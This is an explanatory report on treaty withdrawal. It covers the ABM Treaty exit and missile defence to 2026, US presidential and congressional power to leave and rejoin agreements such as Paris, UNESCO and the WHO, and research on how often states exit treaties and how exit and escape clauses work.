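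The reaction is puzzling because the United States built so little. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* counts 44 interceptors as of 2021, 40 at Fort Greely and four in California. Even if every one worked, they could stop fewer than 3% of the 1,700 warheads at the lower end of the Moscow Treaty's range. The ABM Treaty would have allowed more than twice as many interceptors at Grand Forks, but it forbade this system because the interceptors are at other sites and protect all 50 states.

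Russia and China were therefore responding to what the United States might build later. Carnegie notes that both worry about future defences that could leave them open to coercion. A limit reassures a rival because a party that leaves it still needs time to build what it forbade, which is called breakout time. Breakout time was about two years for the first few interceptors, since the American system became operational in 2004, and decades at least for a shield that could stop a large Russian attack. That helps explain why Russia could be so calm in 2002 and still start to prepare. Breakout time under an AI agreement might be shorter.

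### Missile defence and arms control in 2026

Nearly a quarter of a century after the exit, the United States still has no defence against a large missile attack. Marc Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defense, told senators in April 2026 that the country had a "very limited", single-layer system designed against a small attack from North Korea (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported in 2024 that the Pentagon planned to field a new interceptor from 2028 but had not dealt with significant risks in its development.

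President Trump ordered something much larger in January 2025, a defence against missiles from any adversary, now called Golden Dome. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a more modest plan in September 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that by 2028 he wants to link existing systems to protect against attacks by small nuclear powers and surprise strikes on US leaders. Newer technology would follow by 2035. He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that carrying out the president's full order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

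The clearest break with the ABM Treaty is a plan for interceptors in space, which Article V barred the United States from even testing. By August 2026 twelve contractors had passed the first ground tests, and flight tests are due to start in 2027. The Pentagon may never buy the interceptors, which Guetlein acknowledged might prove unaffordable (Defense One, *Space-based missile defense may cost too much*, 2026).

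The limits on offensive weapons also ended when New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's limits for a time. Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

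Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the missiles or missile defences of the United States and Russia.

The 2002 withdrawal does not explain all of this. Russia signed New START eight years later, and the war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal have done damage more recently. But the treaty's drafters expected limits on defence and offence to support each other, and negotiators now have to start without either.

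### Why no later president went back

With no treaty left to rejoin, a later president would have had to negotiate a new one with Russia and win two-thirds of the Senate vote, which is 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. New START passed by only 71 to 26 in December 2010, even though it mainly limited offensive weapons and continued a kind of agreement that both parties had supported for decades. A treaty restricting American defences would have had less support. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) notes that successive administrations built today's defences with the support of Congress.

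The defences are another obstacle. Article VIII of the old treaty required the parties to dismantle any system outside its limits. Reviving those terms would mean removing the interceptors that the United States keeps in Alaska and California because of North Korea. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and has since tested missiles that could reach American cities, so a threat that looked speculative in 2001 became a good reason not to return to the treaty. A new treaty could permit the existing interceptors and ban further ones, but Russia would want something in return for accepting them, and an agreement between two countries would not bind China.

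Bush gave notice in his first year, and the exit took effect about 17 months into his term. Even a notice period of one or two years would not have given the decision to another president. By the next inauguration, in January 2005, the first interceptors were already in their silos. President Biden could cancel the WHO notice in 2021 because the exit was still pending and he needed nobody else's agreement. Bush's successors faced a completed exit and would have needed another party's agreement to restore the treaty.

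### The same clause in other hands

In December 2001 Kirgis warned that if Russia accepted the American reasons, other countries might treat them as a precedent for leaving arms control treaties with similar clauses. The record since then is mixed. It includes the Open Skies Treaty, which is often listed with these treaties although its exit clause does not mention supreme interests.

| State and treaty | Notice | Must it cite extraordinary events? | Result |
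|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1993 | Yes | Suspended in June 1993 |
| United States, ABM Treaty | December 2001 | Yes | Ended June 2002 |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | January 2003 | Yes | Exit declared, status disputed |
| United States, INF Treaty | February 2019 | Yes | Ended August 2019 |
| United States, Open Skies Treaty | May 2020 | No | US left November 2020 |

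The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. When the United States gave notice in 2019, it accused Russia of deploying a missile that broke the treaty, which Russia denied. This reason fit the withdrawal clause much better than those given in 2001, because the accusation concerned exactly what the treaty banned, but it did not make the exit any easier to reverse. Van Loon, in *The Case For Keeping The INF Treaty*, found "a profound sense of uncertainty" during the notice period about what would follow. Sixteen days after the exit, the United States tested a ground-launched missile of a kind that the treaty had banned. It had adapted an existing naval missile, so the breakout time to a first test was close to zero.

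Open Skies allowed its 34 members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The American exit took effect on 22 November 2020, after Biden had won the presidential election but 59 days before he took office. The treaty continued among the other members, so Biden could have tried to rejoin. His administration decided against it in May 2021, citing Russian violations, and Russia left that December. A treaty with many members can continue after one state leaves, which allows that state to seek to return, but its main rival may leave before it does.

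North Korea used the clause on 12 March 1993, when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its three months' notice would have ended on 12 June, but it "suspended" the notice on 11 June, after talks with the United States. In a 2001 reply to Kirgis, the lawyer André de Hoogh asked why the United States, the most powerful state in the world, should be able to claim extraordinary events to leave a treaty when it had urged North Korea, a small state, to stay in one.

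On 10 January 2003 North Korea revived its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared that it would be out the next day, because it had already served all but one day of the notice period. Since it had first used the withdrawal clause a decade before, it did not need the American exit from the ABM Treaty seven months earlier as a model.

Whether this was lawful depends on whether North Korea revoked its notice in 1993 or validly paused it. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect, but has no rule for pausing one. If North Korea revoked its notice, it had to give another three months' notice and send a new statement to the Security Council. If a pause was valid, any member could pause its notice one day before it took effect and keep the right to leave on a day's notice indefinitely. Treating the notice as revoked is more sensible,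 because allowing pauses would make the notice period almost useless as a warning. The treaty's members have never formally decided the question, and when North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, they still had not agreed whether the treaty applied to it.

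## Who in Washington can leave, and who can bring the country back

Exit clauses apply to the United States as a single party and don't specify who in its government decides to leave. In practice, presidents have decided alone. Republican presidents gave all six notices of withdrawal from UNESCO, the WHO and the ABM Treaty without waiting for a vote in Congress. Joe Biden brought the country back twice and George W. Bush once.

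### What the Constitution leaves out

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present agree. It does not mention how to end them.

For about a century presidents usually shared the decision to leave a treaty with Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). In 1798 Congress passed a law releasing the country from four treaties with France. During the 19th century Congress, or occasionally the Senate alone, authorised exits in advance, ordered them or approved them afterwards. William McKinley departed from this practice in 1899, when he ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own authority. Over the next hundred years it became normal for presidents to act alone.

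Supporters of presidential power argue that a president should be able to leave a treaty without the Senate's consent, just as a president can dismiss a cabinet member whom the Senate confirmed. Opponents reply that the Constitution ranks treaties with statutes as the "supreme Law of the Land", and no president can repeal a statute alone. Neither comparison fits well, because a treaty is both a law at home and a relationship with another government. The president's best argument is that presidents have long withdrawn from treaties on their own. Most scholars now accept that a president may leave a treaty if international law permits it and Congress has not forbidden it.

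### Goldwater and Kucinich

In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan on 1 January 1980, as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district court ruled in October 1979 that Carter needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. An appeals court reversed that decision on 30 November, and within a month the Supreme Court threw out the case without hearing oral argument.

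The justices could not agree on a reason. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and former State Department legal adviser, sets out their votes in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018). Four thought the case raised a "political question", which courts must leave to the elected branches. Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a body had not opposed Carter. Thurgood Marshall voted to dismiss without explaining why. William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because the case involved recognising a foreign government. The other two wanted a full hearing.

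*Goldwater v. Carter* therefore did not establish that a president may end treaties alone, but it made doing so fairly safe. In Just Security's *Presidential Power to Exit Treaties*, the law professors Sean Murphy and Edward Swaine count about two dozen later exits by presidents acting alone, none of which Congress formally opposed.

Representative Dennis Kucinich and 30 colleagues sued President Bush over the ABM exit in June 2002. A district court dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush* that December, six months after the treaty had ended. It held that the members lacked standing, meaning the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue, because any harm from bypassing Congress fell on Congress as an institution and neither house had authorised the lawsuit. The court also followed the four Supreme Court justices who had called treaty termination a political question.

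Neither case involved a law that forbade the president to leave. Powell wrote that if Congress had formally challenged Carter, the Supreme Court would have had a duty to decide. The State Department later refused to obey a law on how passports record births in Jerusalem, and in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) the Court likewise held that judges could decide whether that law intruded on the president's powers. Judges who hear such a case may still side with the president, as the Court did three years later when it struck the passport law down.

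### Leaving what Congress approved by statute

The United States joined UNESCO and the WHO through joint resolutions, which have the force of statutes. Lawyers call such commitments congressional-executive agreements. The question of who may leave is more pressing for these agreements because Congress approved joining by statute, and a president cannot repeal a statute alone.

Lawrence Gostin relies on this to argue that because the United States joined the WHO through an act of Congress, it needs another to withdraw (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026, *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO*). Even John Yoo, a law professor known for defending broad presidential power, objected in 2001 that letting presidents withdraw from these agreements on their own would amount to "executive termination of statutes" (Leynov, 2023).

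The executive branch set out its position on withdrawal in a 2018 opinion on NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. The opinion came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal advice the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA* summarises its reasoning that Congress had left it to the president to put NAFTA into effect and had not restricted withdrawal. A president can also argue that leaving an organisation repeals nothing, because the resolution that authorised membership remains law and the government merely stops using it.

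That answer works better for UNESCO than for the WHO. The 1948 resolution provided for withdrawal from the WHO without specifying which branch would decide, but it also attached the payment condition. A president who leaves without paying is therefore arguably defying a statute instead of acting where Congress was silent, and American courts are much less likely to accept that. Under the framework they usually apply, set out by Justice Robert Jackson in 1952, a president who acts against the will of Congress can win only if the power in question belongs exclusively to the president.

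### Open Skies: a 120-day wait that never happened

Congress first tried to slow a particular exit in December 2019, when a defence law required the secretaries of state and defense to notify four committees at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. They had to confirm that leaving served national security and that they had consulted the treaty's other parties. President Trump signed the law but reserved the right to disregard this provision.

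On 22 May 2020 the two secretaries told Congress that the president was leaving the Open Skies Treaty at once. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) gave the legal justification in September. It argues that the president alone carries out treaties and speaks for the country abroad, that using an exit clause is part of both tasks, and that Congress therefore cannot impose even a delay. The Congressional Research Service believes this was the first time the executive branch had publicly claimed an exclusive power to leave treaties. Earlier administrations had claimed only that they could withdraw if Congress had not restricted them.

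If the administration had waited 120 days to give notice, President Biden could have cancelled the withdrawal, as he did at the WHO. The earliest date for notice would have been 19 September 2020, and the treaty's own six-month notice period would then have ended on 19 March 2021, 58 days after Biden took office. Instead the exit took effect in November 2020. Some members of Congress protested, but Congress took no formal action.

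### The 2023 law on NATO

In 2023 Congress went further and passed a law that forbids the president to suspend, end or leave the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The law also bars spending on an unauthorised exit and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees 180 days in advance. The Congressional Research Service says it appears to be the first American statute to prohibit a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally.

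The law may be hard to enforce. An early Senate version included a procedure for authorising a lawsuit on behalf of either house, but the final version left it out. Individual members would probably face the same objection as Kucinich. A lawsuit would stand a better chance if a whole chamber voted to bring it, though a chamber controlled by the president's party might never hold the vote. Businesses that rely on special trade rules for NATO countries might also try to sue.

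The Justice Department would presumably side with the president. In Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, a former lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel says it is "pretty clear" that the office would approve a withdrawal despite the law, based on its Open Skies opinion. The article calls the law "the Rubio restriction" because Marco Rubio sponsored it as a senator. He is now secretary of state and might have to sign the withdrawal notice.

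Still, the law would give judges a direct conflict between Congress and the president, which was missing in 1979. NATO's one-year notice period would also give them time to rule, since *Goldwater* took about a year from the president's announcement to the final ruling.

### Should leaving take as many votes as joining?

Koh proposes what he calls the mirror principle, under which leaving an agreement should generally require as much approval from Congress as joining it did. A president could still end alone an agreement that a president had lawfully made alone. Koh draws on two foreign rulings. Britain's Supreme Court required Parliament's approval before the government could start leaving the European Union. A South African court stopped the government from leaving the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and South Africa then revoked its notice of withdrawal.

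Koh's practical argument is that other governments will concede more to an American negotiator if they expect the agreement to outlast the next election. The usual reply is that a country sometimes needs to leave an agreement quickly. In a later book, Koh accepted that a president could suspend an agreement in an emergency and then seek approval to end it.

Murphy and Swaine find no mirror principle in the Constitution's text, its drafting history or later practice. They note that American law is already asymmetrical, because an ordinary statute can override a treaty that needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Their strongest objection is that presidents may stop asking for Congress's approval if it makes an agreement harder to leave. More commitments would then rest on a president's signature alone, and those are the easiest to reverse.

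Under Koh's rule, the UNESCO and WHO exits would have needed majorities in both houses of Congress, and the ABM exit would have needed two-thirds of a Senate that Democrats then controlled. At least the ABM exit would probably have failed. But the rule assumes that Congress is more reliable than the president in keeping international commitments. That was not true of UNESCO in 2011, when President Obama wanted to stay in and keep paying, but laws Congress had passed blocked the funding.

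### Can an old vote bring the country back?

In *Rejoining Treaties* (2020), Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, asks whether, if presidents can withdraw from treaties on their own, their successors can also rejoin them on their own.

She describes three ways the president can bring the country back. The first is to ask the Senate for another two-thirds vote, which has become very hard to win. The second is to rejoin by another legal route, such as an act of Congress. The third is to rely on the Senate's original consent, which in her view remains valid after a withdrawal.

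Her case for the third way begins with the Senate's resolutions, which usually set no expiry date and do not limit the president to joining once. Presidents already ratify some treaties years after the Senate votes. She also makes the structural argument that a president who leaves a treaty should not be able to cancel the Senate's decision as well. A president could not rely on the old consent if its wording ruled out rejoining, two-thirds of the Senate had changed it, or Congress had since passed a conflicting law.

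The closest precedent is UNESCO, which the United States rejoined in 2003 under President Bush, who apparently relied on the 1946 statute that had authorised the original membership. The United States also returned to the International Labour Organization without a new vote. If the WHO ever accepts that the Americans have left, a later president could plausibly use the 1948 resolution in the same way. But these are all congressional-executive agreements, and Galbraith knows of no case in which the United States has rejoined a treaty that the Senate approved.

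Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department arms control official, attacked the theory when some of Biden's supporters wanted to use it to rejoin the Open Skies Treaty. In *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?* (2021), he reads the Senate's consent as permission to act once. If it were reusable, he warns, a president could revive the old defense treaty with Taiwan and commit the country to a possible war with China on the basis of a 1955 vote. The Senate also confirms officials in similar language, and nobody thinks a president could reappoint a former defense secretary without asking again.

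Galbraith answered Rademaker in *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty* (2021). She argues that appointments differ from treaties because the Constitution requires a nomination each time, and that in Taiwan's case, laws Congress has passed since 1979 might cancel the Senate's old consent. She also thinks Rademaker has the balance of power backwards, because a president who can leave nearly every treaty is more powerful if no successor can rejoin alone than if the next president can undo the exits.

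That last point is persuasive. Her answer on Taiwan is less reassuring, because the president would be the first to judge whether a later law had cancelled the old vote, and *Goldwater* suggests that courts might refuse to review that judgment. The Biden administration chose not to rejoin Open Skies, so it never tested the theory.

Rademaker considered two other shortcuts. Congress could approve a return by statute, as it approved a 1972 agreement limiting offensive missiles, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and senators dislike sharing their treaty power with the House. Biden could also have declared Trump's notice void because it ignored the 120-day rule. But he would have had to concede that Congress can restrict withdrawals, and other governments normally accept a notice without checking whether it complied with the withdrawing country's own laws.

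None of these routes would restore the ABM Treaty, because Russia would also have to consent, whether the United States relied on the Senate's 1972 vote or held a new one. For more than two decades, Congress has also funded defences that the treaty banned, and a court might treat that funding as overriding the 1972 vote.

### Paris: out for 107 days

The fastest reversal involved the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, which President Obama joined as an executive agreement, meaning without a specific vote in Congress. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change* records that the administration cited several sources of authority for joining this way, including the agreement's parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

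Under the Paris Agreement, a party cannot give notice of withdrawal during its first three years, and must wait a year after giving notice before it can leave. President Trump announced the American exit in June 2017 but could not give notice until 4 November 2019. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and after a 30-day wait the United States was back on 19 February 2021, 107 days after it had left.

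The three-year bar on giving notice restarted when the US rejoined in 2021 and had expired by the time Trump returned to office in January 2025. He could therefore give notice immediately, and the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, a year into his term. The same clause had delayed the first exit for most of his first term.

The next return will be slower. Only parties to the parent treaty can join the Paris Agreement, and the United States is due to leave that treaty in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, by Galbraith and the former State Department climate lawyer Sue Biniaz, explains that rejoining the parent treaty takes 90 days and joining the Paris Agreement takes another 30. If a president sent the first set of papers on 20 January 2029, the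 United States would be back in the Paris Agreement around 20 May.

The legal basis would be weaker too. Biden could rejoin the Paris Agreement on the same authority Obama had used to join it, but the Senate had consented to the parent treaty. A president who wanted to return to that treaty without a new vote would probably have to rely on Galbraith's untested theory.

### Sixty-six bodies in one order

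The exit from the climate treaty was part of a larger order. On 7 January 2026 President Trump directed his government to withdraw from 66 bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026).

The number overstates the legal change. Galbraith points out in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that the order was an instruction to officials, not a notice of withdrawal, and that most of the bodies are not treaties or independent organisations. Some are informal groups, and many others are offices inside the UN, such as its Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which have no separate membership to give up. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". The United States can stay away from their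 meetings and stop its voluntary contributions, but as a UN member it still owes its regular dues and cannot deduct the share that funds those bodies.

On 28 September the administration gave notice that it was also leaving the Group of States against Corruption, a European monitoring body that was not on the January list. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026) reports that only Russia and Belarus had left it before. In November the United States was set to become the first country to skip its regular review at the UN Human Rights Council, according to ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun* (2026).

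Galbraith expects that a later president will be able to rejoin every body on the January list that still exists. She thinks it will be much harder to convince other countries that the United States will stay, and that the remedy is probably a more engaged Congress.

### What it takes to leave and to return

The table compares the four regimes. The entries on votes describe what presidents have done or could plausibly do, since the law is unsettled.

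| Regime | Step | Votes in Congress | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO: leave | Letter to the Director-General | None | Debts survive, but the US can leave before paying them | 12 to 24 months |
| UNESCO: return | Accept the constitution again | None to rejoin, but the US cannot pay dues without a waiver from Congress | About $75 million a year, plus a plan for old debts | No waiting period |
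| WHO: leave | Notice to the UN Secretary-General | None, though Gostin argues for an act of Congress | Disputed: nothing according to Washington, $130 million to over $400 million on other readings | 12 months |
| WHO: return | Cancel the notice, or accept the constitution again if the exit was valid | Probably none | About $154 million a year, plus a plan for old debts | Same day in 2021 |
| ABM Treaty: leave | Notes to Russia and three other states, citing extraordinary events | None | None | 6 months |
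| ABM Treaty: return | Negotiate a new treaty with Russia | Two-thirds of the Senate | No dues, but possibly the cost of removing defences | Probably years |
| Paris Agreement: leave | Notice to the UN Secretary-General | None | None | 12 months, after a three-year bar |
| Paris Agreement: return | New papers to the UN Secretary-General; from 2027, rejoin the parent treaty first | None in 2021; from 2027, possibly two-thirds of the Senate for the parent treaty | None required to rejoin | 1 month in 2021; about 4 months from 2027 |

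A president can leave any of the four by letter and, under some legal theories, can return to three of them the same way. Paying the dues is harder because only Congress can provide the money. The Congressional Research Service reports that in July 2025 Congress cancelled $201.8 million it had already approved for dues to international organisations. The administration's budget request for 2026 would have cut the account that pays those dues by 83%. A president who rejoins UNESCO or the WHO may therefore start to build up new arrears almost immediately.

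## What studies of many withdrawals show about exit and stability

The United States is an unusual member of any agreement, so its withdrawals from UNESCO, the WHO and the ABM Treaty may not be typical. Researchers have also counted withdrawals by other states, from thousands of treaties and hundreds of organisations. They find that states seldom leave and that about half of those that leave an organisation later return. But the counts exclude treaties between two states, such as the ABM Treaty.

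### How often states leave

Between 1945 and 2004, states ratified multilateral treaties 32,021 times and withdrew from them 1,547 times, or about once for every 21 ratifications. The law professor Laurence Helfer compiled these totals from the records of the UN and other treaty offices. He reports in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that at least one state had left 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%. Withdrawals became more frequent over the period, but no faster than ratifications accumulated.

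Of the treaties from 1945 to 1949, 14% had lost a member, the highest share for any period. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a shelf life, but states had also had more time to leave the older ones.

Many of the 1,547 exits were routine. A foreign ministry may leave treaties that no longer matter, and a state that ratifies a new version of some labour and shipping conventions automatically leaves the old one. In other ways the total is too low, because Helfer left out notices that governments cancelled in time, treaties without an exit clause and treaties between two states. His rules include the American exit from UNESCO in 1984 but exclude the ABM exit and the Soviet bloc's departure from the WHO.

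In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas summarise their 2025 book on withdrawals from such organisations. They searched news archives for withdrawals from 534 treaty-based bodies, each with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, and added cases from the organisations' own archives. They count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and find no recent increase.

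A state is more likely to leave when its preferences have moved away from those of other members. UNESCO's 1983 budget vote of 126 to 1 is an extreme case. States whose power is declining also leave more often. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that these states expect to bargain from a weaker position later. They find no consistent link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, although other researchers have found nationalism more important.

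They also find that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than others. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to write a strict agreement, but states that dislike strict enforcement may never have joined such organisations.

### How common are exit clauses?

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, drew a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the UN, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders recorded the problem each agreement was meant to solve, and a separate group recorded its terms.

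Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70% of 234 sampled agreements let a party withdraw. Escape clauses, which let a party suspend some of its duties without leaving, appear in 19%. Only 13 of the agreements have neither kind of clause and no end date. The WHO Constitution is therefore unusual in having no exit clause and no end date. The sample records what agreements allow, but not how often states leave them.

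Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports that Koremenos and Allison Nau found exit clauses in 60% of an earlier random sample of 142 treaties. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The most common notice periods were twelve months, as in the American terms for the WHO, and six months, as in the ABM Treaty. UNESCO's wait of one to two years is long by comparison.

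Notice periods tend to be longer when each party could gain by cheating while the others comply. Some treaties, such as the Paris Agreement, also bar parties from giving notice for the first few years. These bars tend to be longer when governments want to commit themselves, or their successors, to a policy they may later be tempted to drop. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, notes that Koremenos reached the same two results in her 2016 book.

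These are only tendencies. The ABM Treaty required just six months' notice of withdrawal, even though each side could have gained a great deal by cheating.

### What easy exit does for trust

Governments cannot know how an agreement will turn out, so Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. The clause may persuade more states to join and to accept deeper obligations than they otherwise would. The right to leave that Congress attached to US membership in the WHO fits this theory well.

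Once the agreement is in force, the same clause can do harm, because members may leave, or threaten to, whenever complying becomes inconvenient. Others may then hold back from burdensome steps that are worthwhile only if everyone stays.

Suppose complying with an agreement costs a country 100 at the start and brings it 30 a year for as long as its partner remains. The country needs more than three years to recover its costs. If the partner can leave on six months' notice, the country can count on only 15. If the partner must wait three years before giving notice and another year before leaving, the country can count on 120. The Paris Agreement sets the same waiting and notice periods, although the three-year wait protects a country only at the beginning.

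A longer wait might therefore attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock and colleagues, 2020) discusses this theory for environmental treaties, where each state is tempted to let others bear the costs. But a long wait reassures only governments that fear being abandoned. It gives governments that are more afraid of being trapped a reason to stay out, so drafters need to know which fear is keeping states away.

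A state that leaves a treaty may also find it harder to make agreements later. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt tests this with data on all treaties registered with the UN. He argues that withdrawal mainly damages relations with the treaty's other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with the state that left. The damage from leaving a small treaty would therefore be limited, but leaving UNESCO or the WHO could damage relations with many more states, since nearly every state belongs to both. The ABM exit fits this theory poorly, because Russia, the main other party, signed a new arms treaty with the United States during the notice period.

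### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of responding to a firm or organisation that is getting worse. "Exit" means leaving, and "voice" means trying to change it from within. Parents unhappy with a school can move their child elsewhere or complain to the head teacher. The complaint carries more weight if they could easily leave, but they lose most of their influence once they have gone. Hirschman also worried that if exit is too easy, the people who care most about quality will leave first, and few will remain to press for improvement.

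Helfer applies this to states and gives the American exit from UNESCO in 1984 as an example of exit used to gain voice. UNESCO made offers during the notice period, but two other American notices fit the theory better, because the United States got much of what it wanted without leaving. It gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which limits airlines' liability for accidents, and cancelled the notice after winning changes to the rules. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets terms for international mail. The administration cancelled that notice after negotiating lower costs for the United States, particularly in comparison with China.

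Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. We cannot infer from this how often threats work, since a government may drop a threat because it got its way or because it was bluffing. Even in a single case, it can be hard to tell whether a threat worked. After President Trump threatened to leave NATO in 2018, its members moved faster towards spending 2% of their national income on defence. They had already agreed to that target in 2014, so the threat can explain at most the faster pace.

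Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that organisations sometimes reform after a member leaves, but that exit alone rarely causes deep change. They don't give an overall success rate for threats or exits.

The International Whaling Commission shows why a threat to leave can work at one time and fail at another. In 1959 several members threatened to leave over whaling quotas. Britain and Japan stayed after the commission adjusted its policy, and the Netherlands left but returned in 1962. In 1982 the members agreed to suspend all commercial whaling, and departures did not reverse that decision. Canada left that year. Iceland left in 1992, helped to found a rival body for whaling states, and rejoined in 2002. Japan left in 2018 after many failed negotiations.

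Members of the International Whaling Commission could adjust a quota to keep a whaling state in, but most of them cared more about the whaling ban than about keeping Japan as a member. UNESCO's members have likewise put their position on Palestine ahead of keeping the United States.

### Who returns, and who follows

The finding that about half of withdrawing states return fits UNESCO well. States tend to come back after their own politics or the organisation changes. The long-run rate could be higher than half, because states that left recently have had less time to return.

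The return rate also depends on what counts as leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas include the Soviet bloc's departures from the WHO, which raises the rate, although according to the WHO those states never left.

Most withdrawals do not lead to others. When several occur together, the cause is often a wider conflict or one government's change of policy. The Axis powers and some other states left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization shortly before the Second World War. In the early 2010s, Canada left three organisations after passing an austerity budget.

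Powerful states are a partial exception. In a 2019 article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states are more likely to leave an organization after an economically or politically powerful member does. Their clearest example is the UN Industrial Development Organization, which Britain left in 2012. Eight more states had followed by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark.

It is hard to tell whether the eight followed Britain's example or separately decided that the organisation was not worth its dues. The same doubt applies to Britain and Singapore, which left UNESCO a year after the United States, and to Argentina at the WHO. In all these cases, though, most members stayed. A difficult exit may discourage others from leaving, because governments watch what happens to a state that leaves.

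### Charging for an escape

A government that is allowed to break a rule temporarily might not need to leave the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a mathematical model to work out when such an escape clause helps.

In their model, two countries have agreed to keep trade barriers low. Each would gain in the short run by raising its barriers, but both are better off if neither does. Political pressure from domestic industries rises and falls unpredictably. The countries first negotiate a penalty for using the escape clause, then decide in each period whether to keep to the agreement. A country that uses the clause pays the penalty and then returns to full cooperation.

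An example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose the agreement's future is worth 20 to a government. In nine years out of ten, the government could gain 3 by breaking the rules. In the tenth, when a powerful industry is in trouble, it could gain 30. The government can obey the rules, pay a fee to use the escape clause, or break the rules without paying, which ends the agreement and forfeits the 20.

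| Fee | Ordinary year | Bad year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause and gains 2 | Uses the clause and gains 29 | The agreement lasts, but the government never obeys the rules |
| 10 | Obeys | Uses the clause and gains 20, against 10 from ending the agreement | The agreement lasts, and the government obeys nine years in ten |
| 25 | Obeys | Ends the agreement and gains 10, against 5 from using the clause | The agreement ends in the first bad year |

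Any fee between 3 and 20 gives the middle result. With a fee of 25, the agreement has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting ten years, even if the other country never has a bad year. The example keeps the agreement's value fixed, but in the full model that value depends on how well both sides cooperate. If both governments used the clause every year, the agreement would soon be worth very little to either.

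In practice, trade rules have worked somewhat differently. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade agreement from 1947 to 1994, a country could temporarily protect an industry that imports had seriously injured, but it was supposed to compensate its trading partners or accept retaliation. Helfer reports that members used this clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and that compensation and retaliation eventually played only a trivial part.

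GATT members increasingly relied on escape conditions that a country had to prove it met. Under the World Trade Organization, which succeeded GATT, other members can challenge that proof before a tribunal, as they did when the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002. An agreement can therefore discourage abuse of an escape clause by having someone review a country's reasons for using it, as well as by requiring compensation. The ABM Treaty had no such review.

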